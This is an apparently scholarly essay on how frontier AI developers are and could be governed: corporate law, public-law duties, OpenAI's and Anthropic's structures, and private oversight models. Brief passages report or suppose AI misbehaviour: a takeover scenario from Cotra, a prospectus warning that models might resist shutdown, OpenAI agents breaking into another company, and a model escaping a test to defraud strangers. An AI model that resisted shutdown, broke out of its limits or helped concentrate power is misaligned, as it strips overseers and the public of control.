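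This reply supports regulation, but not the argument's full conclusion. A regulated carmaker still designs its own cars, and no regulator makes it consult pedestrians or explain its design decisions to them. The conclusion requires either that a public body decide or that the company behave like one. It leaves out the ordinary arrangement, in which a company decides for its own reasons within legal limits. To justify more than this arrangement, advocates must show that developers differ from other dangerous businesses.

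The need for secrecy explains why the public cannot see everything a company knows about dangerous capabilities, but it gives the company no reason to keep the information from a regulator. A carmaker can warn the public about bad brakes without helping anyone to attack them, whereas a warning about a software flaw may give attackers what they need. Bank supervisors face much the same problem. They keep their assessments of individual banks confidential, partly because news that a bank is weak can start a run on it.

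Some of a developer's decisions are also irreversible. Just Security points out that nobody can withdraw a model once the company has published its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Publishing the details of a flaw is just as final. But a model that runs only on the company's own servers can be switched off, as Anthropic's models were in June. Where a decision is irreversible, the law needs to act before release rather than award damages afterwards. Drug licensing already works this way, so irreversibility supports licensing but does not obviously require public-law duties.

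The inability to opt out is the weakest of the proposed differences, because pedestrians cannot avoid cars any more than hospitals can avoid shared software.

A better case for public-law duties is that developers choose whom to protect first. When Anthropic selected the members of Project Glasswing, it gave some banks and software companies a head start over others in finding flaws in their own software. Carmakers do not choose among pedestrians in this way. Anthropic's choice was more like rationing a scarce medicine, and people generally expect whoever does that, even a private body, to publish criteria and hear complaints. In the United States, for example, a private non-profit network allocates donated organs under federal rules and must seek public comment on its allocation policies. This supports duties to give reasons and follow fair procedure when a developer decides who gets access,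 but it gives little support for duties covering the rest of the developer's business.

### Could a developer become stronger than the state?

All these comparisons assume that the government can make a company obey. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how that might stop being true. She observes that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. For example, developers use models to find and fix flaws before attackers with similar models find them. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so defenders can use one company's model against another's.

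If AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in capability. Perhaps nothing else could then counter the leading company's system, and the police and the military would have to rely on that company. If the company had trained the system to obey its chief executive, a government that used it would in effect be staffed by agents loyal to that executive. Or the company could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the state.

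Cotra presents this as a possibility that depends on how fast AI research accelerates, and the events of 2026 do not resemble it. In June, the month she published her essay, the American government shut down Anthropic's best models with a single order. But if her scenario is plausible, the state would have to establish its authority before the company pulled ahead, because afterwards it might be unable to enforce a law. That possible loss of control is a much stronger reason to treat developers differently from carmakers than the risk from any one software flaw.

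She proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Someone outside the company would have to verify both. Under the sales rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos internally while withholding it from general sale, a restraint that people praised in April. A law could make an exception for dangerous models, but those models would give a company the most power.

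### The objection to democratising AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes having more people take part directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that broad participation duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that inspire it. These are serious objections to holding a referendum on model releases, but the argument for public authority does not require one. Himmelreich also wants the administrative and executive parts of government to become more democratic, which many advocates of public authority would welcome.

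His remaining objection is more serious. It is that the call for participation rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a real demand for legitimation. A critic of public authority could make the same point about developers. Governments need special justification because they force people to obey, while a developer that holds back a model does not force anyone to do anything. The developer may owe strangers reasonable care, as a carmaker does, without owing them a say in its decisions.

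Stone and Mittelstadt would answer that private power can shape someone's life as deeply as a government's, whether or not it involves force. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) also defend democratisation in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider mistaken, but accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

Much therefore depends on whether only those who coerce others need legitimacy, or whether anyone with great power over others does. The broader view is more plausible for decisions about who gets protection, because a hospital that Anthropic leaves out of Glasswing can do as little about it as one that a health ministry leaves out of a vaccination programme. But the broader view needs a threshold, since almost every large company affects strangers. That threshold could sensibly depend on how severe the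 possible harm is and whether protection is available elsewhere. On that test, a developer whose rivals offer equally good models has less to justify than one that is far ahead.

### Which public?

The same disagreement determines who belongs to the public. On one view, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, which for widely used software would include most of the world. Another view limits that say to people whom the government can force to obey, so foreigners would have none in an American decision, however badly it hurt them. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and they have not settled it.

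Borders give a country some control over ordinary products. A country that distrusts American cars or drugs can refuse to import them, and its own voters can choose the standards. It can also ban an American model, but it cannot keep out an attacker who has used that model to find a flaw in software that its hospitals already run. International agreements add little protection. Chesterman notes that in 2024 the United Nations counted only seven countries that had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and about a hundred that had joined none.

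American public authority could even make foreigners less safe. Under the equities process, the government can keep a flaw secret for use against foreign targets, whereas a company with customers in many countries has commercial reasons to get it fixed everywhere. A hospital in Brazil might therefore reasonably prefer that Anthropic decide, even though the hospital can hold neither Anthropic nor the American government to account.

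Chesterman's comparison with the East India Company complicates this argument, because the Company had public authority. It held a royal charter, and from 1784 a government board in London supervised its rule in India. But that authority came from Britain, where the people the Company ruled in Bengal had no vote.

Abiri doubts that a single set of global rules would be accepted everywhere and suggests that countries could add their own rules to a common set. This would work for how a model answers questions, because a company can vary the answers by country, but not for publishing a flaw, because people in every country can read it once the company publishes it.

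Public-law duties may be easier to extend to foreigners than voting rights. A statute could require a developer to warn software makers on the same timetable wherever they are, and to accept complaints from foreign hospitals. American agencies already consider comments from foreign companies and governments when they write regulations. Foreigners would still have no vote for the legislators who wrote the statute, but it would give them some protection, unlike a law that simply transferred the decision to an American security agency.

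## What duties to shareholders allow and require

Directors of AI developers already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and a statute that made developers hear complaints from hospitals would add to those duties. The law gives boards a great deal of freedom, including the freedom to hold back a dangerous model or to release it. The existing duties do not oblige a company to sell whatever is profitable, though many people assume they do.

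Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's law on directors' duties comes largely from its courts.

### How a court judges a board's decision

If a shareholder sues because the board withheld a profitable model, the court begins with the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. To overcome it, the shareholder must usually show gross negligence in how the directors gathered information, which breaches the duty of care, or a conflict of interest or bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty. If she fails, the court upholds the decision, even if it was unwise, unless it had no rational business purpose.

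Delaware also lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. The exemption cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so most lawsuits against directors depend on proving one or the other.

Directors can breach their duties to shareholders even if they never hear about a danger. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. The state's Supreme Court later explained that directors breach the duty of loyalty if they set up no system at all, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

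*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave more force to directors' duty of oversight. Blue Bell, a Texas company that makes little except ice cream, had a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because safety was critical to a company that sold only food, and the complaint suggested that the board had made no effort to oversee it.

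By analogy, an AI developer's board needs a regular way of learning what its models can do. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. A committee that meets and reads the test results probably satisfies most of the duty. If the committee learned that a model could hack into banks and the board released the model anyway, a shareholder would struggle to win a *Caremark* claim unless the release also broke a law.

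The SolarWinds case shows how much directors' oversight duties depend on other laws. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to the company's software, which reached as many as 18,000 customers. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity, and in 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim. The board's committees had reported poorly, but the court did not think this amounted to bad faith, and the complaint did not show that SolarWinds had broken any law. Blue Bell, by contrast, worked under food safety regulations. A statute on dangerous capabilities would therefore bind the company and also give its directors a stronger duty to check that the company obeyed it.

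In these cases any damages go to the company, so the families of people who died after eating the ice cream had to bring their own claims.

The best-known case limiting directors' freedom to set profit aside is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, charged for very few of them, as the two directors who controlled it preferred. eBay owned about 28 per cent of the shares. The two directors adopted a defence that would have diluted the stake of anyone who tried to buy control, so that the site would keep its culture of community service after their deaths. The court struck down the defence, holding that directors of a for-profit company may not defend a policy whose admitted purpose is something other than the company's value to its shareholders.

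But the court did not order Craigslist to charge more. It reviewed a takeover defence aimed at a minority shareholder, and Delaware judges scrutinise such defences more closely than everyday business decisions. A board that delayed a product would probably get more latitude.

### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly accept lower profits. Delaware's statute doesn't say how much weight they must give to shareholders, to the people the company affects, or to its stated public benefit. A director satisfies the duty to weigh these interests if the decision is informed and disinterested and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it.

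Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2 per cent and shares worth $2 million. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in its November listing, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, a 2 per cent holding would cost about $22 billion, but because the company is now listed, $2 million of shares, or roughly 24,100, is enough.

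A hospital has no such right, however badly the company's conduct affects it. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person is affected by the company's conduct or has an interest in the public benefit. The directors must consider the hospital's interests, but the hospital cannot make a court check that they did. In principle, a group of hospitals could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares and sue as shareholders over a later decision, but they would probably lose because the test is so lenient to directors.

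*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review (2025), reports that scholars doubt such statutes can hold directors accountable for betraying the people whose interests they are supposed to consider. Some scholars also think the form is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies when they consider outsiders' interests.

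### OpenAI's safety clause

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created for-profit subsidiaries to raise money. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake then worth $130 billion.

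Under the terms the attorneys general obtained, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

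These terms come closer to a public-law duty than anything in ordinary company law. They restrict the grounds on which directors may decide, much as a statute restricts a health inspector's grounds for closing a restaurant, and they give two elected officials a continuing role in supervising the company. But the Foundation needs only two directors who do not also sit on the company's board, one of them the committee's chair, so most of its directors can belong to the board they supervise. The published terms also do not require the committee to explain its decisions to the public.

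A private citizen who thinks OpenAI has betrayed its mission has little chance of enforcing it, because typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce a nonprofit's purposes. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Sam Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

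Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury ruled against him without deciding the merits, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and he announced an appeal. The trial suggests that the attorneys general matter more than any private plaintiff, since Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials.

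### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it created in 2023. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors through a special share.

Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, a company spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus. But boards appoint and remove chief executives, so four determined directors could remove Anthropic's on the trustees' behalf.

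Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. For the listing, the company created another special share, which its seven co-founders hold together. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the other three directors, although the founders own only about 10 per cent of the company (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Public shareholders have one vote per share but can never outvote the founders. A hostile bidder therefore cannot take over the company by buying shares on the market, and investors who dislike a costly delay cannot vote out the directors responsible.

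International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the founders' share disappears after a 450-day transition. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts the delay at about three years. Once the share is gone, the directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would still slow anyone trying to replace them.

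It is less clear who would win if the trustees and the founders disagreed. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That fits Anthropic's 2023 statement that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If Zvi is right, the trust is a check on outside investors and on a divided company, but a weak one on founders whose staff support them.

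Nobody outside the company can easily hold the trustees to their purpose. The trust has no named beneficiaries, and Anthropic's legal advisers have said the company and certain long-standing shareholders may sue to enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that this is odd, because shareholders might sue trustees who cost the company money but have little reason to sue trustees who let it take profitable risks with other people's safety.

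CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models might resist being shut down, and that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The company also concedes that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophe. Securities law requires such warnings so that investors can price the shares, but a hospital that reads them will not learn which of its programs has a flaw.

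In an earlier draft, Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend giving up profit now by arguing that shareholders will benefit later. Anthropic was telling investors that it might never make up the lost profit. After *eBay*, it would be risky for an ordinary board to say that.

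### One model under three kinds of company

A hypothetical board is deciding whether to release a new model that would earn $4 billion over the next six months. No statute forbids the release, but tests show that criminals could use the model to break into hospitals' computers, and the engineers want those six months to build better safeguards.

The directors of an ordinary corporation may delay releasing the model and record that an attack on a hospital would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and perhaps provoke another government shutdown like the one in June. They may also release it if they have read the test results and believe the existing safeguards are adequate. They would be unwise to write in the minutes that waiting will permanently cost shareholders money and that their only reason for it is to protect hospitals.

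The directors of a public benefit corporation could write exactly that, provided they had also considered the shareholders. But they could equally decide that $4 billion, and the good that customers would do with the model, outweighed the danger.

OpenAI's directors could not count the $4 billion as a gain to shareholders. If they concluded that an early release would harm humanity, they would have to wait. They might conclude the opposite, for example because hospitals could use the model to find their own flaws, or because a less careful rival was about to release a similar one. They could also consider revenue for another reason, since a company can argue that its mission depends on having enough money to stay at the frontier. The Foundation's committee could still order a halt.

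| Kind of company | Forbids | Permits | Compels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Knowingly breaking the law, or openly abandoning shareholder value | Release or delay, if informed directors think it serves the company | A good-faith effort to learn of critical risks |
| Public benefit corporation | Knowingly breaking the law, or leaving any of the three interests out of the balance | Release or delay, even a delay that costs shareholders for good | The same effort, and a balance between the three interests |
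| OpenAI on safety questions | Weighing shareholders' financial interests | Whichever choice the directors believe serves the mission | A decision on the mission alone, and obedience if the committee orders a halt |

The first row gives some support to defenders of ordinary company law. The business judgment rule already protects a cautious board, so directors need not fear ruinous liability for delaying a dangerous product. A claim that fiduciary duty forced a company to release a model is almost certainly wrong.

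Critics of the companies can reply that duties to shareholders allow directors to be cautious but don't require it. The same rule also protects boards that take risks, so a hospital can't rely on directors to choose caution. Pettit's objection to the kind master applies here too, because even when directors are cautious, the hospital still depends on their goodwill.

Shareholders' own reasons for caution are also limited, because they can lose no more than their investment. A board loyal only to them has good reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy the company, but no financial reason to care whether the damage is ten times what the company is worth. Investors who own shares in many companies would bear some of that wider damage through their other holdings. Index funds, which invest this way, are likely to buy a good part of Anthropic's stock, but they could not outvote its founders.

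### Amoral drift

Directors who are free to be cautious may find caution harder each year. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). In their model, a company forgoes some profit to stay clean, and a bidder offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to make the company dirty. Many shareholders would prefer a clean company, but each holds too few shares to change the outcome, so she feels no responsibility for it and accepts the offer. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect such a bid and make the company dirty themselves. Even without a bidder, they may do so because they wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise profit.

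OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to prevent this by limiting shareholders' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they should have guarded instead against their employees, whom they had paid in shares, and the technology firms that had invested huge sums in them and supply their computing power. The chapter calls these employees and investors "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can cripple the company by leaving.

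The chapter's main evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors owed no duties to shareholders, and nobody had formal authority to overrule them. But OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares, threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft, which provided OpenAI with money and servers, promised the staff jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

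This is one episode, and the chapter describes its own account as speculative. Employees may have had other reasons for siding with Altman, including loyalty and anger at a board that had explained itself badly. Still, it shows that a board with full legal authority can lose to people the company cannot replace. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel was telling clients and investors at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could happen.

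Since its listing, Anthropic has been well protected against the drift that Hart and Zingales described, because the founders' votes can defeat a hostile bid. It is more exposed to the drift described in the Harvard chapter. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of its shares and also sell it computing power. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal, with almost $70 billion due within a year. The amount due within a year is slightly more than its annual revenue would be at the third-quarter rate, though it also has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. With such commitments, the company would find it hard to afford a long delay to an important model, whoever controls the board. Employees who hold shares can also now see every day how much caution reduces the value of their holdings.

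The evidence so far does not show that drift is inevitable. Anthropic already had powerful suppliers and well-paid staff when it kept Mythos Preview from general sale, and other developers have since paused or delayed models. But Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast that spring, and it is easier for a company to be cautious when it can afford to lose some sales.

The chapter considers some remedies within the company. A developer could tie employees' pay to safety targets, or issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets those targets. But the targets are hard to measure, some harms appear long after employees' shares have vested, and few investors would buy such bonds. The chapter concludes that people who think AI seriously threatens society "should not leave it to private ordering to solve the problem".

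### Would wider duties help?

One response is to require directors of every developer to serve the people its models endanger as well as its shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita doubt that this would change much. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they argue that directors follow their incentives, which favor shareholders because shareholders elect directors and executives earn much of their pay in shares. They contacted companies whose chief executives had signed a well-known pledge to serve all stakeholders, and asked whether the board had approved it. Of the 48 that answered, one said yes. Chief executives would presumably have consulted their boards first if they had expected the pledge to change how their companies behaved.

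Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider the interests of employees and others besides shareholders. The directors negotiated well for shareholders and often for executives, but obtained very little for anyone else. This is good evidence that merely allowing directors to consider other groups does little for those groups when money is at stake. The evidence applies less directly to Anthropic, where trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the board.

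Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that directors who answer to everyone can justify almost any decision by pointing to somebody who benefited, so in practice nobody may be able to hold them accountable. They add that the promise of responsible boards may weaken the demand for legislation. Gantt makes a similar complaint about private restraint.

The law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies that collect personal data are "information fiduciaries" which, like doctors and lawyers, owe loyalty and care to the people whose secrets they hold. Someone might extend the idea to AI developers, which also hold knowledge that could hurt people. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the original version in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Facebook's directors already owed loyalty to shareholders, who profited from the exploitation of users' data, and Khan and Pozen doubted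 that the company could be loyal to both groups. They also feared that the comparison with doctors would flatter the companies and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limits on the companies' size or business model.

A duty of loyalty to those at risk is also hard to apply to developers. A hospital with flawed software has confided nothing to Anthropic, whereas a patient chooses a doctor and confides in her. The hospital's interests may also conflict with those of others at risk, since an early warning that helps one hospital protect itself could give attackers a way into another. A duty of loyalty to all of them would therefore give a developer's board little guidance.

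Balkin answered the charge of divided loyalty by pointing out that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. A duty that a statute imposes on the company therefore takes priority over shareholders' profits. This is a good answer when the duty is specific. If a statute required a developer to warn a software maker within 30 days of confirming a flaw, the developer's directors would not have to weigh the warning against profits. But a general duty of loyalty to everyone at risk would leave the board to decide what loyalty meant, and its decision would be almost as hard to challenge as board decisions are now.

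## The case for private governance and how it has worked so far

A specific duty, such as a 30-day deadline, works only if whoever writes it picks a sensible number and updates it as circumstances change. Supporters of private governance doubt that legislators and regulators can do this for frontier AI. They would rather rely on the companies, or on private bodies that inspect them, though most also want some state backing.

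### Why private bodies might do better

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. A regulator who wants to understand a car can buy one, take it apart and use published physics to predict how it will behave. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of computing steps that nobody can yet interpret, universities cannot build a copy to experiment on, and trade secrecy hides how the company made it. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments therefore know mostly what the companies have chosen to tell them.

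This is a good reason to let companies choose how to make their models safe, but not what the government may know. Hadfield herself wants a law requiring developers to register their most advanced models and confidentially disclose what they have learned about the models' capabilities and risks.

Rules also go out of date quickly. The policy researcher Dean Ball gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Lawmakers had defined frontier models by thresholds, such as the computing power used to train them. Developers then found that a later round of training could make a model much better at reasoning, and many of the thresholds would have missed the new models. Thresholds can also become too broad, since one that covers only the largest companies today will cover much smaller ones as computing gets cheaper. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*,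 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello.

If a legislature had copied Anthropic's 90-day disclosure deadline into law in the spring of 2026, the law would soon have allowed developers three times as long as Anthropic now allows for severe flaws. A legislature can let an agency set the deadline instead, but American agencies often take years to write a rule.

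The need to act quickly is a separate worry, but it is a reason to write the duties carefully and let review come after the decision, rather than a reason to have no duties. Suppose a developer learns that criminals are already using a flaw in hospital software. If it had to hear everyone affected before it acted, the delay would help the criminals. But public law has long allowed for emergencies. An American agency can skip public comment when it has good cause, and a health inspector can close a restaurant at once and hear the owner afterwards.

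Ball also objects to a central AI regulator because officials who depend on companies for information tend to adopt the companies' view, and because teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professions would press the regulator to protect their jobs. Congress might also underfund it, as it has underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties support those controls, yet the bureau's computer systems are out of date. A private body could hire faster, raise money from philanthropists and use new technology sooner. It could also pass safety information between rivals, who fear that sharing it directly would bring an antitrust investigation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already does some of this.

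Ball asks why people who distrust monopolies accept one in regulation. One answer is that a company cannot leave a monopoly regulator for a more lenient one. A private inspector funded by fees has a reason to please whoever pays it, so it can be captured at least as easily as a ministry. Much depends on what the state does to prevent such capture.

### Four ways to divide the work

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite advise regulators to start with persuasion and become harsher only if a company fails to cooperate. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid, with advice and warnings at the bottom, where most cases end, followed by fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence. Companies cooperate at the lower levels because they know the harsher sanctions exist. A developer that was slow to report a flaw would get a telephone call, and one that hid flaws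 repeatedly might lose the right to operate.

Ayres and Braithwaite also describe enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is an offence. Anthropic could keep its disclosure policy under this scheme, but it would need the agency's approval to lengthen a deadline. To stop the regulator and the company from becoming too friendly, they propose giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue. Sharing information about unpatched flaws this way would be hard, although a few representatives might take an oath of secrecy.

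In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compare three ways to regulate a company. The state can tell it which equipment to use, which suits an industry whose firms are much alike. It can set a required result, which suits risks that inspectors can measure. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, the state can regulate each company's planning by requiring it to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and keep records, as food producers do for contamination. Frontier AI seems to fit this third approach, because nobody can measure how close a model came to helping with a catastrophe.

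The state must still decide what counts as a plan, inspect the records and punish companies that merely fill in forms. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) offers some evidence that requiring plans can work. She studied about 31,000 American factories and found that toxic releases fell further in the 14 states that required planning. Those factories could count the pounds of chemicals they released, but AI developers have no similar measure of danger.

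In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators, and require each developer to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways of achieving those outcomes. The government would check their work and revoke the licence of any regulator that let its clients fall short.

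Europe has a market of this kind for medical device certification, and it shows the danger. Manufacturers choose and pay a private body to certify their quality systems, under government supervision. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Health officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after women around the world had received the implants. Such a market works only if the government notices bad inspectors before the public suffers, so the government still needs its own expertise.

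Ball's proposal would let a developer opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. The body would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful injury. Several bodies could compete, under government supervision and with safeguards against lax certification.

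Ball defends the exchange by comparing AI to electricity and telephones. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the telephone company, because people use telephones in too many ways for the company to police. He adds that only about half the money defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But if criminals used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital would lose its claim against the developer and would bear the loss itself unless the law provided another source of compensation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei, by contrast, thinks a developer that obeys every AI regulation should still pay for harm that its carelessness causes.

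The liability protection Ball proposes covers only misuse by customers. He wrote in 2025 that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, the company could and probably should be liable. So the certificate he proposes would not have protected OpenAI from liability when its own agents broke into another company in July 2026.

California passed two laws in this area in September 2026. SB 813, which Ball's former organisation Fathom championed, began in 2025 as something close to his proposal. Under the original bill, the attorney general would designate private bodies for three years at a time and could revoke their designations. These bodies would certify AI models, withdraw certificates from those that fell short and report to the legislature each year. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. Legislators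 amended the bill more than once, and critics objected especially to the defence, so developers would need to check the signed text before relying on it.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law demands. It also set standards for their reports and independence, and let people complain to the agency about them. Enrolment lets the public know who the auditors are, but it is weaker than a licence, which would require auditors to prove competence.

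All four mechanisms give the state a role in governing developers. In the first, it keeps the harshest penalties for itself. In the second, it inspects the plans, and in the other two it authorises the inspectors. These arrangements would also partly meet the conditions for legitimate power, since a public body would have approved the rules and could withdraw its approval. They do less for the hospital, which has a right to be heard only under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, and only through a group that represents it.

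### The nuclear operators' institute

The best-known success of private governance in a dangerous industry began with a failure to pass on a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut off cooling water, but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his colleagues to alert other plants, but no clear warning went out. In March 1979, a valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

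A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of 1979 the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every American nuclear operator joined. Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). One of the institute's early tasks was to collect reports of mishaps, work out which ones mattered and tell every plant about them.

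The institute's main tool was peer inspection. Every year or two, a team of perhaps twenty people spent about two weeks at a plant. Some worked for the institute, and others were experienced operators on loan from other companies. They watched crews at work, compared what they saw with the institute's written standards and reported to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive. The institute also gave each plant a grade. It kept the grades from the public but told the chief executives at their annual meeting how their plants compared, and most of them disliked doing badly in front of the others. The industry's mutual insurer took the grades into account when it set premiums.

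Embarrassment was not always enough to make a company act. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, it took an order from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then told the owner's board that senior management was the problem, and the company's leaders soon left.

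American reactors became much more reliable in these years. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from roughly seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. Nobody can say how much of this the institute achieved, because the federal regulator was also tightening its rules. Both the institute and the regulator missed corrosion at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining.

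This candour depended on secrecy. The institute gave its reports on mishaps to the regulator on condition that they stayed confidential. A campaign group sued to see them, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them, because the institute had handed them over voluntarily and did not normally publish them. People living near a reactor therefore could not read what the operators told one another about its safety. A similar body for AI would probably give hospitals no more access to what developers tell one another about dangerous capabilities.

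The chemical industry tried something similar with fewer of the supports. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. For years the program had no outside inspectors and did not expel members that ignored the code. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. They suspected that poor performers had joined to improve their reputations.

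### Which of these conditions AI has

| Condition | Nuclear operators after 1979 | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One member's disaster hurts all | Another meltdown might have closed every plant | Partly true, though rivals might also win the customers of a disgraced company |
| Members can afford to help one another | Most were local monopolies with regulated prices | They compete for customers, staff and investors |
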